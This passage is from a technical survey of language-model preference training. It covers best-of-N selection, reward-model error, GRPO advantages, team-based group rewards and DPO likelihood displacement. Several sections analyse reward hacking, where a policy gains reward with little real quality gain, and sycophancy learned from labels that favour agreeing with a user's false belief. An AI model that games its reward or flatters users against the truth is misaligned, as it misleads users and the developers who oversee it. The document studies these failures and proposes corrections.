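As $N$ grows, the result depends on an ever smaller group of top-scoring responses. At $N = 64$, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *Whether or Where?*). In the example with a few high-scoring corrections, agreement rises to 89% at $N = 8$, then falls back to 50% at $N = 100$ and to 3% at $N = 500$.

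The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the highest scores are right. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates what happens under the exponential formula when a reward model ranks some responses in reverse order of quality. If it reverses the best responses, the policy can look acceptable after a little training and then collapse as it moves further from the reference model. If it ranks the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the policy still comes close to the best possible result after moderate training.

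Whether optimising a reward improves quality also depends on the type of error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than under a bell curve, a policy can earn a very high reward with almost no gain in quality, even while its KL divergence from the original model stays small. If they are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy under the KL penalty does improve quality. Gui and colleagues found the same division for best-of-N, except that even bell-shaped errors can make selection worse than picking at random if they are largest for bad responses. In real pools of answers from several domains, they found few cases where a larger $N$ eventually made results worse, all of them in code generation. Those tests measured correctness on tasks with checkable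 answers, so they provide little evidence about tone or agreement.

### Tracing the gap back to labels

If a reward model scores agreement above correction, it must have learned to do so from labels on *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Training on a pair of agreeing answers raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so if the answers are equally common, the average score for agreeing answers stays the same. The reward model could learn from a million such pairs which way of agreeing people like best, but it still wouldn't learn whether they prefer agreement to correction.

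Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs in a *mixed-pair bias statistic*. For the Bradley-Terry model it is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing response from the reference model and $y_0$ is a random correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores, so $B(x)$ equals the average reward gap. The gap of 0.5 in the muscle example corresponds to labelers choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, this mild preference raises agreement from 30% to 41%.

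$B(x)$ can be negative even when most comparisons favour agreement, because log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons with corrections. But the tactful answers score 0.41 above the corrections and the fawning ones score 4.6 below, so agreeing answers average about 0.09 less than corrections, and weak optimisation makes agreement rarer.

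Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority is, but it is realistic only when the majority is narrow. For agreement to win 90% of mixed pairs and still have the lower average score, an example of this kind needs unpopular answers that win fewer than about one in $10^{19}$ comparisons.

Preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model can also break the link, as they did with the five people and three colours. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is at least $B(x) - \varepsilon / (\delta(1 - \delta))$ if all the true and predicted win rates on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$ and the predictions are wrong by $\varepsilon$ on average. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, a $B(x)$ above about 0.22 guarantees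 a positive gap.

The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so $B(x)$ can be positive for users on both sides of the same dispute. Balancing a dataset between the two sides therefore won't remove it. Labelers may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, which would make reward models trained on such labels more sycophantic. They don't test this, but developers could test it by giving the same pairs to independent labelers.

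### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. Among all the policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, they find the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*$. It is the policy that results from subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

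$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the muscle example, when corrections score 0.5, the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.5, so both kinds of answer score 0.5 and agreement stays at 30%. If corrections score 1.5, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change the reward model's ranking within each group. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on both $\beta$ and the rewards, so developers would have to recalculate it after changing the strength of the KL penalty.

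This correction only prevents an increase. A model that agrees with 30% of false beliefs before training will still do so afterwards. Developers also need to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising all agreement would also penalise confirming true statements. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of work and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average level of agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

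The hardest requirement is a reliable detector of agreement. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier, or a linear probe that reads the signal from a model's internal activations. But users often only imply what they believe, and a neutral answer can look much like a soft endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they haven't tested whether their minimal version preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

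### What exact optimisation leaves out

Like the Borda theorem, these results assume unlimited preference data and a freely adjustable score for every response. They also assume that training reaches $\pi^*$ exactly. Real reward models' scores contain errors that the labels don't explain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats such errors as an extra factor in the exponential formula. It gives an example in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

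The formula for $\pi^*$ also doesn't show how long training takes to reach it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the starting model is likely to produce. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores vary more, and the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

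Low reward variance is a particular obstacle for rare behaviours. Suppose all responses with a behaviour get one score and all responses without it get another. The variance is then $p_1 p_0$ times the square of the gap between the scores, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of responses with and without the behaviour. For a behaviour that appears once in a thousand responses, with a gap of 1, the variance is about 0.001. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy shows this behaviour in 96% of responses, but a training run of ordinary length may stop long before reaching that level.

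Some algorithms don't converge to $\pi^*$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, showed that GRPO is one of them, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group and its penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. With two possible answers, GRPO still shifts probability towards the one with the higher reward, but the size of the shift follows a different formula. Using unscaled rewards and the ordinary KL penalty restores $\pi^*$.

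It is also easy to implement the intended penalty incorrectly. Developers have to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that several common estimators push the policy, on average, in a different direction from the true penalty. One exerts no push on average, so changing $\beta$ should have no systematic effect. When two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters were trained on mathematics problems, the estimator with the correct average push gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. A threshold calculated from the $\beta$ in a training script may therefore be wrong for the policy it produces.

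## How the other samples in a group set the direction of an update

The exact solution $\pi^*$ compares each response with everything the reference model might have written. Real training approaches that solution through many small updates, each using only a few sampled responses. In several of the main algorithms, those responses also serve as one another's baseline.

### From a reward to an update

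Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model by *policy gradient*. The policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt. For each one, the algorithm computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction in which the model's parameters $\theta$ would have to move to make that response more probable. It multiplies each direction by the response's advantage $A_i$ and averages the results:

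$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, can use the reward itself as the advantage. If every reward is positive, the update then pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and pushes harder for better responses. Most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, ideally the average reward that the current policy earns on that prompt. Algorithms differ in how they estimate this average, which can't be known exactly.

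*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a second network, called a value function or critic, to predict the reward still to come from the text so far. PPO also *clips* its updates. Once a token's probability has moved by about 20% in the direction set by its advantage, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. Without clipping, PPO did very badly on a set of simulated robot tasks. Clipping seems to matter less for language models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that it took effect less than 5% of the time in preference training, and that removing it made little difference.

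Ahmadian and colleagues recommend a cheaper baseline, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. GRPO uses the average of the whole group, $\bar r$, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

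Neither needs a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO for mathematics, argues that group averages suit reward models because these models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group's average also removes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO more generally, to align a model with human preferences.

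Including a response in its own baseline only shrinks its advantage slightly. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that $r_i - \bar r$ is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times the RLOO advantage, so a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. Apart from this scaling, GRPO's advantage differs from RLOO's only because it is divided by the standard deviation.

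### The same score in different groups

Suppose a response scores 0.6 in a group of four.

| Scores of the other three | Group mean | Leave-one-out advantage | Advantage over group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.27 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.27 | −0.2 | −1.63 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first group makes the response more likely and the second makes it less likely. In the third, the standard deviation is zero, and by convention GRPO sets every advantage to zero. The rewards then have no effect on the policy, whether the four responses were all excellent or all terrible.

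Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between scores that are almost equal. If the four scores are 0.601, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.599, the first response gets an advantage of +1.41, as large as in the first row. A reward model's random errors could easily produce differences that small.

### The comparison is already in the policy

Training is comparative on average even without subtracting the group's mean. Without the subtraction, a single update in which the policy produces a response scoring 0.6 makes that response more likely, but the average update does not always do so.

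If the baseline $b$ doesn't depend on the response it is subtracted from, its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = b\, \nabla \Big(\sum_y \pi(y)\Big) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one for any parameters. So as long as a response's reward depends only on that response, an independent baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

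The comparison arises because the probabilities of all the responses must sum to one. A simple softmax policy gives each response a number, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Raising one response's logit therefore lowers the probability of every other response. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the changes to the logits in each update sum to zero.

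In the example of the user who thinks that muscle turns into fat, agreement scores 1.0 and correction scores 1.5. If the policy agrees 30% of the time, its average reward is 1.35. The table shows how one sample pushes the logit for agreement.

| | Policy agrees (30%) | Policy corrects (70%) | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +0.70 | −0.45 | −0.105 |
| Baseline of 1.35 | −0.245 | −0.045 | −0.105 |

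Without a baseline, agreeing answers get an upward push whenever the policy produces them. Corrections get a bigger push more often, and each of those pushes lowers the logit for agreement, so that logit falls on average. Adding the baseline keeps the average update the same with far less noise, and in this case every individual push also has the right sign.

The general rule, which appears in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), is that the average push on a response's logit is proportional to

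$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

A response's logit therefore rises when its reward exceeds the policy's average reward, with or without a baseline. The group's mean reward is an estimate of that average. If the reward includes a KL penalty, the same rule applies to the penalised reward.

If the same policy produced both groups in the earlier example, the opposite signs for the response that scores 0.6 are due to sampling luck and average out over many groups. If the second group came from later in training, the reversal is systematic. For example, a policy might put 50% of its probability on a response with a reward of 0.2 and 25% each on responses with rewards of 0.6 and 0.9. Its average reward is 0.475, so the 0.6 response gains probability. Once training has moved those probabilities to 10%, 30% and 60%, the average is 0.74 and the 0.6 response loses probability, although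 its reward hasn't changed.

In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters instead of each having its own logit. An update that changes the probability of one response therefore also changes the probabilities of similar ones, so a response can become more likely because a similar one scored well.

### When a baseline does more than reduce noise

Noise can affect where training ends, because the policy generates its own future data. With a low baseline, most sampled responses have positive advantages, so the policy becomes more likely to produce them again, which reinforces them further. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this "committal" behaviour. It proves that the natural policy gradient algorithm can settle on an inferior policy when it uses the baseline that minimises noise, while some higher baselines guarantee that it reaches the best policy. *The Role of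 Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) builds on the suggestion that discouraging early commitment may matter more than reducing noise. Both analyses concern small problems with a fixed list of actions, and a language model already trained with supervised fine-tuning may be less prone to this problem.

PPO's critic can also change the average update. PPO usually replaces some of the later rewards with the critic's predictions, so errors in those predictions become errors in the direction of training. This wouldn't happen if the critic were used only as a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO relied on the predictions, and the version that used actual rewards throughout, with the critic only as a baseline, got the highest reward.

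Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group affects the update, but not the sign of any advantage. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, while each of eight correct answers in a group that size has an advantage of 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the lone correct answer may have been a lucky guess, in which case the update reinforces guessing most strongly.

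*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the result a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes leaving out the division. Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this bias using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one. For very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time get 14% of the total push without the division and 25% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14% to 17%.

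With more than two possible rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the average direction of an update. Suppose 70% of a policy's responses score 0.5, nearly all the rest score 1.0, and a rare response scores 0.6. The average score is about 0.65, so without the division the rare response's logit would fall on average. But in a group of two, the division turns any difference into +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower. The rare response has the higher score in about 70% of its pairings, so its average advantage is about +0.4 and its logit rises. GRPO with two samples therefore ranks responses as Borda count does, by how often they beat other responses, which here are drawn from the policy's own output. The effect fades in larger groups, where the standard deviation varies less from one group to the next.

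### Groups with equal scores

If the policy answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, all $K$ samples get the same mark with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math problems would produce no signal at $K = 8$, and 17% even at $K = 64$. In 64 attempts at each problem, Llama-3.1-8B was always right or always wrong on about 11% of them.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the scores in a group are equal, only the KL penalty, if there is one, acts on the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training a small mathematics model on 190 problems that it had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

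Reward models give finely graded scores, so exact ties should be rare in preference training. A milder version of the problem remains when all the responses share a feature, as with pairs of agreeing answers. If all eight responses to a prompt open with a compliment, any reward for complimenting cancels out, and the policy can learn only which compliment works best.

Developers have several ways to handle groups whose samples all receive the same score. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists some of them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements. GRESO predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts. RL-ZVP builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

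In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the group instead, by asking the policy to write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group. They trained on about 4,300 problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Compared with standard GRPO, this raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 31.5 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for one with 4 billion. Other changes helped less consistently. Adding imaginary zero scores to the group's statistics, for example, pushed every correct answer up without comparing it with anything real. This improved the smaller model's average but cut the larger one's to 35.9 or less.

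### Are group advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that advantages estimated from the group's mean are biased when the group contains both right and wrong answers. On average, the estimates are too low for prompts that the policy solves less than half the time and too high for prompts it solves more than half the time. Over all groups, including those with equal scores, the average error is zero. Their main theorem covers right-or-wrong rewards without division by the group's standard deviation.

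On a very hard prompt, the mean of a mixed group, one with both correct and wrong answers, is higher than the policy's true success rate. Suppose the policy solves the prompt 10% of the time and the group has eight samples. A mixed group contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%, and the average over mixed groups is 17.6%. A wrong answer in such a group therefore has an average advantage of −0.17, when its true advantage is −0.10.

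This bias matters less for the direction of training than it may seem. In this example, 43% of groups are entirely wrong and contribute nothing. If we count those groups as zeros, the average advantage is −0.0875 for wrong answers and 0.7875 for correct ones. Both are seven-eighths of the true values, which is the same harmless factor of $(K-1)/K$ as before. Leaving out groups that contribute nothing can rescale the average update on a prompt, but it can't change the update's direction.

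Yang and colleagues' remedy gives extra weight to correct answers on hard prompts and to wrong answers on easy ones, with difficulty measured against the policy's recent success rate. Adding it to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.6 to 52.5. These gains are good evidence that the weighting helps, but weaker evidence that the bias was hurting GRPO's performance, because extra emphasis on rare successes could help for other reasons. The theory extends to graded rewards if developers discard groups whose scores are too close together. If they keep every group, as they can with a reward model, this source of bias disappears.

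### When the reward depends on the group

The argument that a baseline does not change the average update assumes that each reward depends on only one response. Some rewards break this assumption on purpose. For example, reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so developers may add a bonus for differing from the other samples. Rewards that count how many other samples a response beats also break the assumption.

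Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens then. They split a response's effect into two parts. $\text{own}(y)$ is the average reward that $y$ itself receives, and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the average total reward that the other samples receive when $y$ is in their group. If the reward treats all the other samples alike, the average update is proportional to

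$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\big(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\, \text{ext}(y)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Raising the group's average reward requires $\alpha = 1$, which credits a response for everything it does to the group's scores. REINFORCE with a baseline that ignores the group has $\alpha = 0$. RLOO and GRPO without the division have

$$\alpha = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The minus sign comes from RLOO's baseline, which is the average reward of the other samples. When $y$ affects those rewards, subtracting the baseline also subtracts $y$'s influence on them. For ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$, so it drops out and the three methods agree.

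GRPO in effect gives each response its own reward minus the average of the others', and these differences sum to zero across the group. Gao and colleagues therefore describe it as a zero-sum tournament. When a response's reward depends on the other samples in its group, GRPO favours responses that lower the others' scores as well as responses that score well themselves.

The problem is clearest with a diversity bonus and two samples. Suppose each response is worth 0.8, and both get a bonus of 1 if they differ. Two different answers score 1.8 each and two identical answers score 0.8 each, so the advantages are zero in both cases. Both samples always receive the same bonus, so it cancels in $r_1 - r_2$, and GRPO trains the policy as if there were no bonus. With $K$ samples, a symmetric pairwise bonus keeps a fraction $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$ of its proper weight, which is a third for four samples,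 three-sevenths for eight, and always less than half.

Their correction, *Team-GRPO*, restores $\alpha = 1$. If $R$ is the total reward of a set of responses, the advantage of response $k$ is

$$A_k = R(\text{group}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\, R(\text{group without } k)$$

This equals $K$ times the change the response makes to the group's average reward. With only two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method estimates the second term from the rest of the batch.

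### Matching a spread of opinion

Sometimes the aim is for a model to reproduce the range of answers people give. Gao and colleagues used a reward for this that equals twice the share of people who gave the sampled answer, minus the fraction of the other samples that match it. Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B. Their formulas predict that training will settle at these points:

| Method | Share of A after training |
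|---|---|
| Team-GRPO, any group size | 60% |
| REINFORCE | 70% |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 73% |
| GRPO, 4 samples | 80% |
| GRPO, 2 samples | 100% |

With two samples, the penalty for matching cancels, leaving only the reward for popularity.

One test of the prediction used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Its error was the squared error between its distribution of answers and the real one, on 510 questions that weren't in the training data. Before training, the error was 0.20. After 200 steps with two samples per question, GRPO had raised it to 0.49, and on 97% of test items at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. REINFORCE reduced the error to 0.13 and Team-GRPO to 0.08. With larger groups, GRPO's error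 was about 0.18, whether it used four samples or eight.

The same pattern appeared in open-ended writing. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct answers a model gives in ten attempts, the untrained model averaged 4.3. Training with two samples per prompt and a reward that multiplied quality by diversity reduced this to 2.7 with GRPO and raised it to 4.6 with Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. However, the average quality of the first attempt was 9.0 with GRPO and 8.5 with Team-GRPO, so users who only want one answer get a worse one on average from Team-GRPO.

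Developers can sometimes get the same result by increasing the bonus. If the bonus is symmetric and each group has four samples, tripling it gives GRPO the right average update. With two samples, no increase works. When the reward multiplies quality by diversity, there is generally no increase that works exactly.

The trained-model results all come from LoRA runs of at most 500 steps on one 9-billion-parameter model. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers tested clipping with repeated use of each batch only in simulation, and they used no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, GRPO might stop well short of giving the same answer every time, but these experiments don't measure how far short.

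## How direct preference optimisation depends on its reference model

GRPO compares each response with the others the policy wrote in the same group. Standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, without sampling from the policy, and measures both responses in each pair against a reference model. By default, the reference model is a copy of the policy from the start of DPO training, as in the experiments in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026).

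### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the equation that expresses a reward in terms of the best policy under a KL penalty, $r(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ for a real language model is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss on a pair:

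$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation uses the *implicit reward*, $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, in place of a score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The formula also fixes that constant, because the implicit reward is positive exactly when the policy makes a response more probable than the reference model does.

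A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model if the reference model is available. If it isn't, the usual fallback is to set $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 1 and score responses by the policy's probability alone, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. This can change which response ranks higher. Suppose training raised a long answer's log-probability from −25 to −20 and lowered a short answer's from −9 to −10. The long answer has the higher implicit reward, but without the reference model the short one scores higher because it was more probable both before and after training.

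### What a pair does to the policy

Gradient descent on this loss moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The part in square brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. It has the form of a policy-gradient update for a group of two responses, except that the label fixes the signs in advance. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate.

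Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that a small step of DPO raises a response's probability exactly when its true chance of beating its opponents in the data exceeds the chance that the implicit rewards predict. The predicted chance starts at 50%, so a response that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes more likely at first. If the policy overshoots and its implicit rewards predict 70%, the response's probability starts to fall, even though the labels haven't changed. The two chances match at the optimum. The same match made a reward model's scores follow Borda count, so implicit rewards follow it too, under the same conditions.

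The theorem does not account for how an update on one response affects others. In a language model, these effects can be large enough to reverse the result.

### A better loss and a less likely answer

The loss on a pair depends only on the gap between its two log-ratios. Take this example:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −10 | −12 |
| Log-probability after training | −11 | −15 |
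| Log-ratio | −1 | −3 |

The gap has grown from 0 to 2, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. But the chosen response is now $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −9 and the rejected one had fallen to −13. In the example, the two responses together have lost about two-thirds of their probability. Other responses have gained it, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on which ones.

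The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even though the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, though several groups had already reported it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats it as a critical problem. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, saw it when they trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, also found it on test pairs the policy hadn't trained on.

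Training doesn't always make the chosen responses less likely. They became more likely when Razin and colleagues trained on the UltraFeedback pairs whose responses were least alike, according to a measure the researchers devised.

### Why the chosen response falls

The gradient suggests one cause. For a small step on a single pair, the change in the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to

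$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The first term comes from pushing the chosen response up, and the second from pushing the rejected one down. If the responses are similar, so are their gradients, and the second term can outweigh the first. Yang and colleagues found that $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In those pairs, pushing down the rejected response also lowers the chosen one, though not always by enough to cause a net fall. Many pairs in the dataset are very close. In one of them, the responses differ only in whether they describe Dan, who fetches a coke, as the protagonist.

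Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure with the same form but the opposite sign, using sums of the model's internal vectors for each response instead of gradients. They ranked the pairs in a dataset by this measure, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher a group ranked, the more probability its chosen responses lost. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses.

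Training on one preference pair can also affect others. When Kim and colleagues took a single training step on one pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as their theorem predicts. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to updates on one response affecting similar text elsewhere.

Other accounts start from the fact that many policies can minimise the DPO loss. Kim and colleagues prove that if a policy minimises the loss, it still does so after we shrink the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor and give the freed probability to any other responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty version of the RLHF problem, in which the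 KL penalty covers only responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every solution to the faulty problem gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$ (about 0.37) of its reference probability. These proofs show that the loss permits displacement, but not that gradient descent will produce it.

### When a fall is part of the lesson

Some chosen responses would lose probability even with a perfect optimiser and a perfect reward. Under the exact KL-penalised optimum, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds a threshold, and a chosen response can have a higher reward than the rejected one without reaching that threshold. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model gives 10% of its probability to a chosen response with reward 1, 10% to a rejected response with reward 0, and 80% to other responses with reward 2. The optimal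 policy gives the chosen response only 4.3%. RLHF would reach this result by scoring the other responses. DPO has no labels for them, so when a chosen response loses probability in DPO, the responses that gain it may be better or worse.

Won and colleagues argue that displacement is a natural part of learning broad preferences. Labels for general instructions reflect many qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety. In their view, learning from these labels spreads the policy's probability over a wider range of answers. The reference model usually gives the chosen responses high probability, often because developers have just fine-tuned it on them, so spreading probability more widely makes those responses less likely.

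To test this, they built a variant of DPO that widens the gap while keeping the chosen responses' probability from falling. After training on Magpie-G27, the variant had a win rate of 24.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 25.4% to 30.0% for ordinary DPO, depending on $\beta$. With Magpie-Pro, the variant scored 19.6%, within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%. The variant did better than DPO on question-answering benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning. Preventing displacement therefore seems to hurt performance on open-ended tasks and improve it on factual ones, but the Arena-Hard differences are small, and the argument linking them to the breadth of the preferences is informal.

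### Where the probability goes

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes squeezing, in which both responses in a pair lose probability to outputs the model was already confident in. Whether this is harmful depends on what those outputs are. Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case, training models on one prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, but the words that gained most were variants such as "yes", so the meaning stayed the same. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

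A one-dimensional example shows how a model can learn the opposite of the chosen answer. Suppose one number represents how negative each word is, with 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, a training step moves the model's internal state by the chosen word's number minus the rejected word's, which is −0.5. Each word's logit then changes by −0.5 times its own number, so "Never" loses 0.75, "No" loses 0.5 and "Yes" gains 0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real models use thousands of dimensions and also adjust the words' vectors, but Razin and colleagues' theory is based on the same kind of product.

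They found the same effect in safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance, using a reward model to break ties. Both models they trained already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the prompts had two refusals. DPO reduced Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates also fell when they trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers.

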